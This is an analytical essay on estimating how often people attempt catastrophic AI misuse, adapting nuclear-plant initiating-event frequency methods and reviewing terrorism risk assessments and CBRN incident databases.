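# How often malicious actors attempt catastrophic misuse of AI: estimating the starting frequency

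## How nuclear plants measure initiating events, and what the counterpart for AI misuse would be

Catastrophic misuse of AI means the deliberate use of AI systems to cause harm on a very large scale. Discussion centres on attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and on cyberattacks against infrastructure that many people depend on. Estimating the risk requires knowing how often people try, how many of them could succeed, how much an AI system adds to their chances, how often safeguards stop them, and how much damage follows when safeguards fail. Developers can test in a laboratory how much help a model gives, but not how often people attempt such attacks.

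Nuclear engineers start their risk estimates from a number of just this kind. Their method, probabilistic risk assessment, goes back to a US government reactor study of 1975 known as WASH-1400, which the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) counts among the method's first uses on an engineered system. The method answers a shortage of accidents. A car insurer can estimate next year's crashes by counting last year's. As Smith (2022), in *U.S. Nuclear Industry Processes for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, points out, that approach needs a large database of accidents, and the nuclear industry has none. What the industry does have is a long record of ways in which an accident could have begun. Engineers count those beginnings, then work out how often a beginning would end in damage. (SaferAI, a non-profit that models AI risk, has borrowed the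 same precedent for cyberattacks.)

### Initiating events and event trees

An initiating event is the occurrence that starts an accident sequence. *Initiating Event Rates at U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (Johnson and Ma, 2023) defines it as an unplanned event in a running reactor that requires the plant to shut down to reach a stable state. For example, a coolant pipe might break, the feedwater pumps might stop, or the outside grid might lose power. In nearly all cases, the plant's safety systems respond and nobody outside the plant notices.

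An event tree lays out what could happen next. It begins with the initiating event and works forward. At each safety system the tree splits into a branch where the system works and a branch where it fails, and each branch carries a probability that depends on everything earlier along the path. (A fault tree runs the other way, from a failure back to the combinations of broken parts that could produce it.) For any one path through the tree:

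risk = frequency of the initiating event × probability that the safeguards fail, given the event × consequence of the failure

The frequency is measured in events per year, the probability has no units, and the consequence might be measured in deaths or dollars, so their product is an expected harm per year. Adding the products for all the paths gives the plant's risk.

Loss of offsite power is one example of an initiating event. A reactor needs electricity even after it shuts down, because the fuel keeps giving off heat that pumps must carry away. If the grid connection fails, diesel generators on the site have to take over. At US plants the connection fails about 0.024 times per reactor-year. *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events* (Ma, Wierman and Kvarfordt, 2021) records 136 diesel generator failures to start in 61,363 demands, or about 0.0022 per demand. At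 a plant with a single generator, the grid connection would therefore fail and the generator would fail to start about 0.00005 times a year, or once in roughly 19,000 reactor-years.

With two generators, multiplying by 0.0022 again is valid only if the machines fail independently. That would give once in more than eight million years, but one batch of bad fuel or one repeated maintenance error can disable both. The second generator's branch therefore needs the probability of failure given that the first has already failed, which is higher. Later branches cover whether the generators keep running and whether the crew restores the grid in time. Every path starts from the figure of 0.024, so if that figure is wrong by a factor of ten, every result in the tree is too.

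### Where the frequencies come from

The US government's Idaho National Laboratory compiles initiating-event frequencies for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American reactors. *Analysis of Loss-of-Offsite-Power Events* (Johnson and Ma, 2024) counts 32 losses of offsite power in running reactors between 2009 and 2023. These events could have happened at any time during 1,362.25 reactor critical years, which is the exposure. A reactor critical year is 8,760 hours during which one reactor sustains a chain reaction.

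| Initiating event | Events | Reactor critical years | Mean frequency per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of offsite power, all causes (2009–2023) | 32 | 1,362.25 | 0.024 | Plant reports |
| Loss of offsite power, fault within the plant (2009–2023) | 6 | 1,362.25 | 0.0048 | Plant reports |
| Small pipe break, pressurized-water reactors (2003–2020) | 0 | 1,096.5 | 0.00031 | Plant reports and expert panel |
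| Small pipe break, boiling-water reactors (2003–2020) | 0 | 573.8 | 0.00032 | Plant reports and expert panel |
| Large pipe break, pressurized-water reactors (2003–2020) | 0 | 1,096.5 | 0.0000059 | Plant reports and expert panel |
| Large pipe break, boiling-water reactors (2003–2020) | 0 | 573.8 | 0.000012 | Plant reports and expert panel |

The pipe-break rows come from Ma and colleagues, the others from the loss-of-power study.

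To get from a count to a frequency, analysts usually assume that events arrive independently of one another at a constant rate, λ. The number of events n in an exposure T then follows a Poisson distribution:

P(n) = (λT)ⁿ e^(−λT) / n!

The rate that makes the observed count most probable is n/T. For all losses of offsite power, that is 32/1,362.25, or 0.0235. But when n is zero, the estimated frequency is also zero, which wrongly implies that an event is impossible because it has not yet happened.

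The standard repair is Bayesian. The analyst begins with a probability distribution for λ, the prior, and updates it with the data. Where the plants look alike, the laboratory uses the Jeffreys prior, which is proportional to 1/√λ. Statisticians like it because it adds very little information of its own, and because the answer does not depend on whether one writes the problem in terms of events per year or years per event. After n events in an exposure T, the updated distribution for λ is a gamma distribution with a mean of

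(n + 0.5) / T

In effect, the analyst adds half an event to the count. Johnson and Ma found six losses that began with a fault in the plant itself, so the estimate is 6.5/1,362.25, or 0.0048 a year, with a 90% credible interval from 0.0022 to 0.0082. The raw ratio is 0.0044, so the extra half event makes little difference when the count is six.

Some plants are much more exposed to weather than others, so Johnson and Ma handle the total for all causes differently, fitting a distribution across plants. It runs from 0.0014 a year at the 5th percentile to 0.070 at the 95th. Had they treated all reactors as identical, the Jeffreys formula would have given nearly the same mean but an interval of only about 0.017 to 0.031. The national average is well known, but thirty-two events across some ninety reactors are too few to determine the rate at a particular plant.

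Treating the losses as independent is also an approximation. Over the same 15 years, there were 43 losses at running and shut-down reactors, and 13 of them came from six incidents that each affected several reactors at the same site. Losses that cluster like this provide less information than the same number of independent losses.

### Estimating the rate of something that has not happened

In the same study, no reactor lost offsite power because of a failure in the wider grid during 121.17 reactor-years of shutdown between 2009 and 2023. The Jeffreys mean is 0.5/121.17, or 0.0041 a year, and the 95th percentile is 0.016.

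For rare attacks the exposure is likely to be far shorter. Suppose one kind of attack has not occurred anywhere in 30 years of good records. The Jeffreys mean is 0.5/30, or about 0.017 a year, and the 95th percentile is about 0.064. The median is lower than the mean, about 0.008, because the distribution is concentrated near zero and has a long right tail. This record is therefore compatible with one event in sixteen years and with one in several centuries.

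A quicker calculation needs no prior. If the true rate is λ, the chance of seeing no events in T years is e^(−λT). That chance drops to 5% when λT reaches 3.0, so 3/T is a 95% upper bound on the rate. This is known as the rule of three, and for 30 years without an event it gives 0.1 a year. The Jeffreys figure of 0.064 is lower only because that prior gives more weight to low rates. A flat prior, which treats all rates as equally likely, would give 0.1 as the 95th percentile and 0.033 as the mean, double the Jeffreys mean. Both priors are acceptable, so when there are no events to count, the choice between conventions can change the estimate by a factor of two or more.

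A short record makes the estimate more uncertain, and chatbots built on large language models have been in wide use for only about four years. If nobody had attempted a given kind of attack with their help in that time, the Jeffreys mean would be 0.125 attempts a year with a 95th percentile of 0.48, and the rule of three would give an upper limit of 0.75. Four years without an attempt would therefore be consistent with either a negligible rate or nearly one attempt every two years.

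### Pipe breaks and expert judgement

The nuclear industry faces a similar problem with pipe breaks. The classic accident that designers plan for is a break in the piping that carries coolant through the reactor. Idaho National Laboratory (2007) defines a large break at a pressurized-water reactor, the most common type in the United States, as one equivalent to a hole more than six inches across. Between 2003 and 2020 these reactors had no large or small breaks. Because the counts and the exposure are the same for both sizes, any estimate from the record alone must give both the same frequency of 0.5/1,096.5, or 0.00046 a year. Yet the published mean for large breaks is about one-fiftieth of the mean for small ones.

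Some initiating-event frequencies rely partly on expert judgment. In 2008 the NRC published NUREG-1829, in which a panel of specialists estimated break frequencies for six sizes of coolant leak. The panel drew on operating experience, calculations of how cracks grow, and carefully specified reference cases that each member used as a baseline. *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident Frequencies for the Standardized Plant Analysis Risk Models* (Eide, Rasmuson and Atwood, 2008) describes how the NRC's plant models came to use the panel's estimates.

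The published distributions show how much the experts contribute. The second parameter of a gamma distribution behaves like years of experience. For small breaks at pressurized-water reactors it is about 1,300, of which operators logged 1,096.5, so most of the weight comes from observation. For large breaks it is about 51,100, so on this reading about 98% of the apparent experience is the panel's judgement.

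The NRC has since had the panel's work checked. Sallaberry, Brust and colleagues (2025), in *Reexamination of NUREG-1829 Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequency Estimates*, went through the worldwide record from 1970 to 2024. In pipes wider than six inches they found 1,314 cases of cracking or other degradation and 108 leaks through the pipe wall, but no failure that let out 100 gallons a minute or more. They could not count breaks, so they counted the faults that come before breaks and multiplied:

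break frequency = rate of precursor faults × probability that a fault becomes a break

Sallaberry and colleagues' new estimates for the three largest leak sizes are at least ten times lower than the panel's. The correction is real but only partly independent, because they took the probability that a fault becomes a break from the panel's answers and assumed that it still holds. Their estimates are lower because the rate of faults fell after plants changed their water chemistry, treated their welds and inspected more often. American boiling-water reactors recorded 648 precursor faults in large pipes up to 2004 and 28 in the two decades after.

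The nuclear industry measures only its common initiating events. For the rarest, it counts precursors and judges how often a precursor leads to the event itself.

### What makes the nuclear counts usable

These counts are reliable largely because the events are precisely defined. A loss of offsite power counts only if all of a reactor's safety circuits lose power at once and every emergency generator has to start and take up the load. The count excludes partial losses, losses where another outside line picks up the load automatically, and losses during which the reactor keeps running. Two engineers who read the same incident report should agree on whether to count the event, and the instruments will have recorded what happened.

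Exposure is just as exact, because operators report how long each reactor runs. US rules also require them to file a report with the regulator when a reactor shuts down unexpectedly, and engineers with plant experience read every report. Johnson and Ma count an event as an initiating event only if the reactor was running, the shutdown was unplanned, the plant was a US commercial one and the operator filed a report. The last condition excludes almost no events, because operators must report them. It would badly distort most crime statistics, because unreported crimes may outnumber reported ones.

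Nuclear analysts can also pool data from some ninety reactors, which together produce about ninety years of exposure every calendar year. An analyst of worldwide catastrophe has only one world to observe, and so gets one year of exposure. Dividing the world into countries or people multiplies the exposure, but this helps only if the parts are similar or differ in ways that someone can model. Even reactors don't fully meet this condition, as the variation in how often they lose offsite power shows.

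Rates also have to stay stable long enough to be measured. For each type of event, Johnson and Ma choose a baseline period in which the rate shows no trend and conditions resemble the present. For rare events, they can go back to 1988. For losses of feedwater, which are common but have become less so, they start in 2011. Choosing such a period for AI misuse is hard because the technology changes within months. Too few years resemble the present, and people in earlier years had different tools.

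Finally, misuse differs from a pipe break because attackers choose when to act and can wait until nobody is watching. Smith, Youngblood and colleagues (2021) note in *Treatment of uncertainties for security-related design aspects of advanced reactors* that the NRC's safety goals leave sabotage out of the risk figures.

### From intent to success: the counterpart for AI misuse

Applying the method to AI misuse requires choosing an initiating event. The natural candidate is the start of an attempt, where an attempt means sustained effort towards an attack and not just talk or curiosity. Many people who wish for a catastrophe never act, most who act may have no prospect of causing one, and some who could cause one will fail, so the count shrinks at each stage. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic.

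| Level of the funnel | Share of the level above | Count |
|---|---|---|
| People with intent | – | 10,000 people |
| Attempts started | 1 per 100 people per year | 100 a year |
| Attempts by capable actors | 1 in 50 | 2 a year |
| Successes | 1 in 10 | 0.2 a year |

The question "How often do people try to cause a catastrophe with AI?" has several correct answers in this table, depending on what counts as an attempt. The answer could be 100 or 2, or once in five years if only completed attacks count. The top row gives the number of people at a given moment, which can be converted to a rate only if we know how often such people act.

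Mixing levels produces large errors. The success rate of one in ten applies only to capable actors. An analyst who multiplies it by all 100 attempts will expect ten catastrophes a year, which is fifty times too many. The reverse mistake is easier to make. Across all attempts, only one in 500 succeeds, and an analyst who applies that rate to the two capable attempts will expect one catastrophe every 250 years, when the table implies one every five years.

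The event tree should start with the number of attempts by capable actors, meaning people or groups that could carry out the misuse if they tried. The nuclear definition of a loss of offsite power similarly excludes partial losses because they do not test the whole emergency supply. An attempt that would fail on its own does not test any safeguard, so counting it as a defeat for the attacker makes the safeguards look more effective than they are. Completed catastrophes are also a poor starting point because they are too rare to count, and their frequency already includes the effect of existing safeguards, so it cannot show what would happen if one were removed.

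An actor's capability can depend on AI, so it is cleaner to judge it as if the safeguards had failed and to give each safeguard (refusals, monitoring by the developer, controls on materials, the police) its own branch. This avoids counting the same protection twice. Suppose a person could build a weapon only with a model's help, and the model refuses. If the analyst calls that person incapable, the refusal has already lowered the attempt rate, and a later branch for "the model refuses" would count it again. An actor judged capable in this way may still be caught, lose heart or make a mistake.

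Uplift, the increase in what an actor can do because AI is available, enters this calculation in three places. Better models can turn incapable actors into capable ones, which raises the rate of capable attempts even if the number of people who try stays the same. They may also lead people to try who had held back because the project looked hopeless. And they can raise the chance that a capable actor succeeds. Even a complete count of past attempts would give at most the starting values of these terms.

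Analysts of nuclear terrorism already divide their problem in a similar way. According to the National Academies, the US agency responsible for the nuclear stockpile splits the probability of a scenario into the probabilities of acquiring, processing, fabricating and using nuclear material, partly because it may have more confidence in some of these terms than in others. The same report gives terrorists' acquisition of fissile material as an example of an initiating event. An event tree that begins there starts late in the sequence, so its starting frequency already combines the rate of attempts with the chance that an attempt gets that far.

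Capable attempts at misuse are harder to count than faults at a nuclear plant, because counting them requires judging what could have happened. Plant records show whether a safety circuit lost power, but reasonable investigators will disagree about whether a man arrested with a notebook and some laboratory glassware could have gone on to kill thousands. A count of capable attempts will therefore nearly always be a count of something broader, multiplied by a judgement about the share that was serious. Sallaberry and colleagues estimate the frequency of large pipe breaks this way, but they had more than a thousand documented faults to start from and a theory of how cracks grow.

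## Whether deliberate acts can be given a frequency

The NRC estimates frequencies for pipe breaks that have never happened, but not for attacks on reactors. In 1986 the commissioners adopted a policy on how small the risk from reactor accidents should be. They left out sabotage and the theft of nuclear material because there was "no basis on which to provide a measure of risk" for them. In the same passage, which Smith and colleagues quote, the commissioners promised to keep such risks at "their present very low level". To call the risks very low, they must have had some rough estimate in mind, but they had no figure they could defend.

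Sabotage complicated the policy from the start. In 1980, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's advisers proposed a goal of no more than one large-scale fuel melt in 10,000 reactor-years, according to the agency's 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. They doubted that anyone could show with high confidence that the true frequency was much lower, partly because of the possibility of sabotage.

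A citizens' group later argued in court that the NRC should have considered the risk of sabotage at the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Limerick Ecology Action v. NRC*, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in 1989 that the NRC had reasonably concluded that the risk assessment techniques of the day offered no meaningful way to measure sabotage risk. The court was reviewing only whether the agency had acted reasonably, so it did not have to decide whether such measurement was impossible.

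In place of a frequency, the NRC uses a design-basis threat: an imaginary attacking force, with a set size and set abilities, that every plant must be able to defeat. Analysts then estimate how well the defences would do. *Methods for the Enhancement of Security Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (Huning and Harrison, 2021) gives the usual formula:

probability that the defences work = probability of interrupting the attackers in time × probability of then defeating them

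*Advancing Nuclear Security* (Pickrell, Abdelhaq and colleagues, 2025) proposes that plants use this probability to justify changes to their security plans, and describes a trial at the Monticello plant in Minnesota. The probability covers what happens once an attack has begun, so it supplies the second term of the risk formula but not the first. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's proposed rule, *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), would make security rules more "risk-informed", but the regulations it amends are still built around design-basis threats.

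The 1986 exclusion is still policy, but engineers dispute whether its reasoning holds. Huning and Harrison think a full risk assessment for security is unlikely, because attacks do not begin with random failures, too few have happened to give a reasonable range of uncertainty, and attackers learn from what others have tried. Rivers (2021), in *Risk Informing Security At The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, partly blames managers, who rejected their staff's proposals for a structured approach and chose piecemeal projects.

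A working group on nuclear risk standards is more hopeful. Its slides, the American Nuclear Society's *A Risk-Informed Framework for Managing Nuclear Facility Security Risks* (2025), concede that nobody has yet developed methods for estimating attack frequencies. But they point out that sceptics also once called the probability of a reactor accident unknowable, and that the NRC now has usable figures for large pipe breaks even though none has occurred. The comparison answers the objection that attacks are too rare, but it does little to answer the objection that attackers learn, because the panel that estimated pipe breaks was assessing steel, which doesn't adapt to safeguards.

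### The bioterrorism event tree

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) assigned frequencies to deliberate attacks, which the NRC had declined to do. Its Bioterrorism Risk Assessment of 2006 ranked 28 biological agents by the deaths that terrorists might cause with them, using an event tree modelled on reactor studies. The first of the tree's 17 stages was "Frequency of Initiation by Terrorist Group", the rate at which terrorists would make attempts over some period. It could take four values, each with its own probability. Later stages covered the attackers' choices and the authorities' chances to stop them. Experts, most of them from a single contractor, supplied the probabilities.

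A National Academies committee reviewed the assessment in 2008. Its main objection, in *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment of 2006*, was that DHS had treated the attackers' decisions as inputs. Experts had to predict what terrorists would do, but the committee thought the analysis should have worked this out from terrorists' goals and what they can see of the country's defences. If scientists found that one agent was far more dangerous than anyone had thought, the expected deaths from that agent would rise, but the probability that terrorists would choose it would stay at the experts' original estimate.

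Another problem with the first stage was that its Poisson rate describes a steady state. The committee accepted the reason for using such a rate, which is that there are very many opportunities for an attempt and a tiny chance that anyone takes a particular one. But it thought that any detected attack, even a foiled one, would almost surely end the steady state. The United States changed so much after September 11, 2001 that earlier probabilities no longer applied. Nuclear rates also shift, as the fall in cracked pipes at boiling-water reactors shows, but those changes took years and the pipes were not reacting to them.

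The committee also found mistakes in the arithmetic for repeated attacks. If each further attack gets past the authorities with a probability of 0.9, an attacker who has succeeded once will on average make 1/(1 − 0.9), or ten, successful attacks in all. The formula in the assessment gave 1.25, and a proposed correction from DHS's contractor gave 91. Even the right formula assumes that the attacker never runs out of equally promising attacks.

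These errors mattered less than they might have because the DHS assessment, whose results are classified, gave only relative risks, scaled so that the 28 agents added up to one. Doubling the number of attacks, with the same mix of agents, would not have changed any of these figures. The committee objected to the scaling and wanted absolute figures, but it also recommended deleting the first stage of the tree. Without that stage, an absolute figure would be in deaths per attack, and anyone who wanted deaths per year would have to get the frequency of attacks from another source.

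### Attackers who know something the defender does not

Gerald Brown, a member of the committee, developed its main objection with the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011). Attackers can study their options, watch the guards and drop whatever looks hopeless, so their choice depends on their own estimate of what would work. The defender's experts have different information, so their probabilities can differ from the attackers' even if the experts are unbiased and well calibrated. Experts are well calibrated if, for example, about one in five of the attacks they give a 20% chance takes place, but an attacker with a friend inside one of the target buildings may know which one will.

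A defender who uses the estimate to spend money where experts expect an attack has less to spend elsewhere. Brown and Cox, quoted in the National Academies' *Security Risk Assessment* (2016), write that such decisions do not adequately "hedge against the different probabilities that attackers may eventually act upon".

Finally, attackers can learn from the analysis. If they discover which attacks the defender considers unlikely, they know where protection is weak, and the assessment changes the behaviour it was meant to predict. The 2016 committee replied that security assessments are secret, but secrecy is only a partial solution because attackers can often see the resulting guards and fences.

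An invented example shows how this can misdirect a defence. A successful attack on either of two targets, A and B, would kill 1,000 people. Attacks succeed half the time at an unguarded target, one time in five where half of the available guards are posted, and one time in ten where all of them are. Attackers have so far chosen A nine times out of ten, so the experts assign 90% to A and 10% to B. If all the guards go to A, the expected deaths per attack are

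0.9 × 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 140

| Where the guards go | Expected deaths if attackers keep to the old pattern | Expected deaths if attackers pick the weaker target |
|---|---|---|
| All at A | 140 | 500 |
| Half at each | 200 | 200 |

According to the experts' figures, the defender should send every guard to A. Attackers who notice this will go to B, where half of them succeed. Splitting the guards looks worse by those figures, but it limits the toll to 200 whatever the attackers do.

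Guarding only A remains the better plan as long as more than 75% of attacks still go there. If 90% of attacks would originally have gone to A, it stops being the better plan once more than one in six of those attackers switch to B. How much Brown and Cox's objection matters therefore depends on how readily attackers change their plans, which is an empirical question. The answer will be different for a disciplined organisation and for a man with a grudge against one building.

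Every figure in the table is for a single attack. The example shows that a defender can be badly wrong about where attackers will strike, but it does not show whether anyone can estimate how many attacks there will be.

### The case for using probabilities anyway

The fullest defence of the DHS approach is *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010), by Barry Ezell, Steven Bennett, Detlof von Winterfeldt and colleagues. Bennett had managed the assessment at DHS, so people on both sides of the argument had a stake in the 2006 tree.

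Their defence rests on the view that probability describes what somebody knows. On this view, a 10% chance of attack summarises the analyst's evidence, and the attacker's intentions are one more thing the analyst knows only in part. The figure does not imply that terrorists choose at random. The working group on nuclear standards quotes Stan Kaplan, who helped to define risk analysis, as calling probability "the science of handling the lack of data".

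Ezell and his co-authors granted that adaptive attackers make the work harder. To address this, they made every probability conditional on a baseline of terrorists' current motives and abilities and the defences now in place. When the defences change, analysts reassess the tree.

In the two-target example, the defender can avoid the mistake by asking the experts where attackers would go if all the guards were at A. If they answer that 90% would choose B, the expected toll is 0.1 × 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 1,000, or 460, and splitting the guards comes out better in an ordinary event tree. The original analysis went wrong because it used the same probabilities for two different situations. The method also works when attackers have private knowledge, provided the experts allow for it in their answer.

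That proviso requires experts to imagine each possible defence, what attackers would notice about it, and what they would then do. The 2008 committee had seen no sign that the Department of Homeland Security's experts had done this. In its *DHS S&T Technical Review of NRC Draft Report* (2008), the department replied that intelligence analysts had considered terrorists' aims and decisions when they gave their probabilities, and had drawn on evidence of what terrorists really do. It added that a second, simpler analysis had confirmed 75% to 80% of its priorities. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but both rankings came from the same department and neither could be tested against a record of attacks.

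DHS made a stronger case when it criticised the alternatives. The committee wanted models in which the attacker's choice is an output. An event tree contains only chance events, whereas a decision tree also has points at which someone picks the best available option. Game theory also lets each side anticipate the other. In the two-target example, a defender who expects attackers to choose the weaker target will split the guards, and doesn't need a probability of attack to decide this.

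But such a model requires an assumption about what the attacker is trying to achieve. The versions the committee proposed assumed that terrorists want to cause as much harm as possible and know how to do it. DHS called this unrealistic, because even the US government's own models could not always predict the consequences of a biological attack. Attackers are guided by the harm they expect to cause, and there is little data on those expectations.

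The National Academies' 2023 report on nuclear war and nuclear terrorism describes adversarial risk analysis, a method intended to address this complaint. The defender assigns probabilities to what the attacker might want and believe, then works out the attacker's best choice under each combination. Adding up the results gives a probability for each attack. The method still relies on expert judgement, but about the attacker's beliefs and aims instead of their actions. The committee thought it better suited to a few well-understood actors, such as North Korea, and not easy to use for opportunistic terrorists, a description that fits many lone actors. All of these models also assume an attacker who already means to act, so they can be used to suggest what such a person will do, but not to estimate how many such people there will be next year.

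Later committees have been closer to Ezell's view. The 2016 National Academies committee agreed with him that event trees are useful for security, found "no fundamental technical limit" to a quantitative analysis, and described this as a substantial departure from earlier committees' conclusions. It compared the field to accident analysis in the early 1970s and expected similar progress. Nine years later, the nuclear standards group still listed attack frequency as the part that lacked a method.

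The 2023 committee was more reserved. It counted probabilistic risk assessment among the methods analysts have applied to adaptive adversaries, and reported that DHS uses event trees for nuclear terrorism. But it thought answers to narrow questions, such as how reliably a detector at a border crossing finds radiation, may be more useful to decision makers than estimates of the overall risk.

For the overall risk, the committee described a cruder approach in which analysts start with bounds that are obviously too high and too low, then move them inwards until they reach values they cannot easily rule out. It warned that the method is largely untested and has the usual weaknesses of expert judgement. The method may still suit an attempt rate, where even an estimate correct to the nearest power of ten would be useful.

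### One adversary or many people

Brown and Cox had in mind an adversary who compares several attacks and picks one. The problem changes if the people who might misuse AI are mostly lone actors with no connection to one another. If a million such people each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of starting an attempt in a given year, the best prediction for any one of them would be no attempt. But the group would average ten attempts a year, with between 4 and 17 in about 97 years out of 100.

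The number of these people who act closely follows a Poisson distribution if there are many of them, each is unlikely to act, and they decide independently. They don't need to have the same chance of acting or to act at random. Each may have reasons that would make the decision quite predictable to a close friend.

In the years after 2001, the Electric Power Research Institute, the research body of the US power industry, used a similar method to estimate how often a reactor would be attacked. According to the 2016 committee, it started with terrorism in the United States as a whole. It reasoned that large attacks take so much preparation that there would be fewer than one a year, that there are many other prominent targets, and that an attack on a nuclear plant would hit only one of the 103 reactors then running. Even if every large attack were on a reactor, the average reactor would face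 fewer than 1/103, or about 0.0097, large attacks a year. That is less than half the frequency of losing offsite power. The bound is crude, but calculating it doesn't require knowing terrorists' intentions.

The assumption that people decide independently is the most likely to fail. Suppose that in one year out of ten a notorious attack, or a new tool, makes everyone in the imaginary million ten times as likely to act. Ordinary years still average ten attempts, but the exceptional ones average 100. The long-run average is 19 a year with a standard deviation of about 27, whereas independent attempts with the same average would have a standard deviation of about 4. An analyst whose records covered only ordinary years would confidently estimate a rate of ten a year. Storms that cut the power to several reactors at once create the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Terrorism has also come in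 waves.

There may also be too few people to average over. In the previous section's funnel, 100 people a year started an attempt and only two were capable actors. If those two tend to come from a handful of organised groups, one arrest or one leader's change of mind could halve the rate, and Brown and Cox's objection applies in full. If they are unconnected individuals, two a year is a meaningful rate but hard to measure. Ten years of perfect records would contain about 20 cases, which would pin down the rate only to within about 45% in either direction.

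### How the rate depends on defences

Even in a large population of unconnected people, the attempt rate differs from the frequency of pipe breaks in one important way. A crack in a pipe grows at the same speed whether or not the emergency cooling works. An engineer can therefore improve the cooling, lower the probability that the safeguards fail, and leave the frequency of breaks as it was. People who are thinking about an attack care whether it will succeed, so for them the two terms are linked:

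attempts per year = number of people with intent × yearly chance that one of them starts, given how likely success appears

Suppose there are ten capable attempts a year and one in ten succeeds, so there is one success a year. A new AI model then doubles the chance of success. If the rate of attempts were unaffected, as the rate of pipe failures would be, there would be two successes a year. But if people hear about the model and the number of capable attempts rises by half, there will be 15 × 0.2, or three successes. Safeguards have the opposite effect. A safeguard that halves the original chance of success would cut successes from 1 to 0.5 a year if nobody had heard of it. If it also deterred three of the ten attempts, there would be 7 × 0.05, or 0.35 successes a year.

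The attempt rate depends on how likely malicious actors think they are to succeed, and they can be wrong. A false belief that a chatbot can design a weapon could lead to more attempts, most of them hopeless. A safeguard could also deter people who think it is stronger than it is. A low number of attempts doesn't show that safeguards are unnecessary, because the safeguards may be the reason the number is low.

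If one company tightens its controls, attempts with its model may fall because people have moved to a competitor's, while the total stays the same. A rate for all attempts should therefore be steadier than a rate for any one model or method.

An attempt rate can be meaningful for a population, but it needs more description than a pipe-break frequency does. Besides the number of events and the exposure, an analyst has to state which defences people faced and which tools they believed would work. A count of attacks from the 1990s, for example, shows how often people tried given that decade's weapons, policing and expectations.

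## What terrorism databases record

The most direct way to estimate an attempt rate is to count past attempts. Several research teams have done this for CBRN attacks by non-state actors, using news reports, court records and other public documents. Nearly all of their cases predate chatbots, and few came close to a catastrophe. Ackerman and Jacome (2018) conclude in *WMD Terrorism* that no non-state actor has ever carried out an unequivocal attack with a weapon of mass destruction. The number of attempts is harder to establish because each team defined an attempt differently.

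### What each database counts

The largest list of terrorist attacks is the Global Terrorism Database (GTD), which comes from START, a research consortium at the University of Maryland, and covers more than 200,000 attacks since 1970. According to Our World in Data's *The Global Terrorism Database*, an attack qualifies only if it is intentional, involves violence or the threat of violence, and is not carried out by an agent of a state. It must also meet two of three further tests, which concern its aim, its intended audience and whether it falls outside lawful warfare. The GTD includes failed attacks but leaves out plots that never reach the point of attack and threats that nobody acts on, according to START's *Frequently Asked Questions*. This works well enough for bombings but badly for biological weapons, because most such projects end long before anyone releases anything.

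A team at the Monterey Institute in California used much broader criteria. Its database, described in *Historical Trends Related to Bioterrorism* (Tucker, 1999), had 415 incidents since 1900 in which terrorists or ordinary criminals sought to acquire or use CBRN materials. An incident could be a conspiracy, an attempt to acquire a material, possession, a threat, use or a hoax. Of 278 chemical and biological cases between 1960 and 1998, 93 were hoaxes. In about 40 years, 55 terrorist and 66 criminal cases involved biological agents, or three a year, and only nine of these were attacks that hurt anyone. The attack with the most victims was in Oregon in 1984, when members of the Rajneeshee cult contaminated restaurant salad bars and gave 751 people food poisoning, none of whom died.

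W. Seth Carus of the US National Defense University wrote case histories of the illicit use of biological agents in the twentieth century. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) uses these histories to report 14 cases in which terrorists were interested in a biological weapon, including eight in which they acquired one.

START's researchers thought existing lists were either too narrow or included events too readily. According to START's *Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Data Portal*, most lists treated every source as equally reliable and made little effort to check that an event had happened. START therefore built a separate database, Profiles of Incidents Involving CBRN and Non-state Actors (POICN), which covers attacks, failed attempts to use an agent, plots and "proto-plots", but not hoaxes. *Pick Your POICN* (Binder and Ackerman, 2019) introduced the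 database with 517 events. START now maintains a larger version on its data portal, and *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) counts 593 events between 1990 and the middle of 2024, including 284 in which somebody used an agent or tried to.

A single group's record can differ greatly between databases. Binder notes that the Chinese government reported 22 CBRN events by one group in 1998. The group was apparently the East Turkestan Liberation Organization, and the GTD attributes one attack to it.

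Most of the 593 events have little to do with catastrophe. About 77% involved chemicals and 22% biological agents. About half of the biological cases concerned toxins, which are poisons that living things make and can't spread from person to person. Only 28 of the attacks used a biological agent, and all of those since 2011 have used a toxin. Opponents of abortion carried out 22 attacks, probably most of them with butyric acid, a liquid whose main effect is a revolting smell. CBRN agents are known to have killed 546 people in the attacks over 35 years, though the true figure is likely to be higher because some death tolls are missing.

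### How much the definition changes the rate

*Breaking taboos* (2023), an article in the *Journal of Peace Research* about insurgents and CBRN weapons, reports 517 cases of pursuit and 224 of use in the POICN database from 1990 to 2017. That averages about 18 cases of pursuit and eight of use a year, though narrower definitions give much lower rates.

| What counts as an event | Events | Years | Events per year | 90% interval |
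|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any pursuit of a CBRN weapon (POICN) | 517 | 28 | 18 | 17–20 |
| Any use of a CBRN weapon (POICN) | 224 | 28 | 8.0 | 7.2–8.9 |
| An individual seeks a biological agent (START's portal) | 48 | 32 | 1.5 | 1.2–1.9 |
| The same, leaving out toxins (START's portal) | 13 | 32 | 0.41 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Terrorists take an interest in a biological weapon (Carus) | 14 | 100 | 0.14 | 0.09–0.21 |
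| A case resembles lone-actor epidemic terrorism (Righetti) | 2 | 30 | 0.07 | 0.02–0.18 |

The intervals come from the Jeffreys method that nuclear analysts use, and they show how far chance alone could have moved each rate. For POICN's pursuits, that is about 7% in either direction. For Righetti's two cases, the top of the interval is about ten times the bottom. The choice of definition makes a much larger difference, since the rate under the first definition is about 280 times the rate under the last. More years of data would narrow the intervals but wouldn't settle which definition to use.

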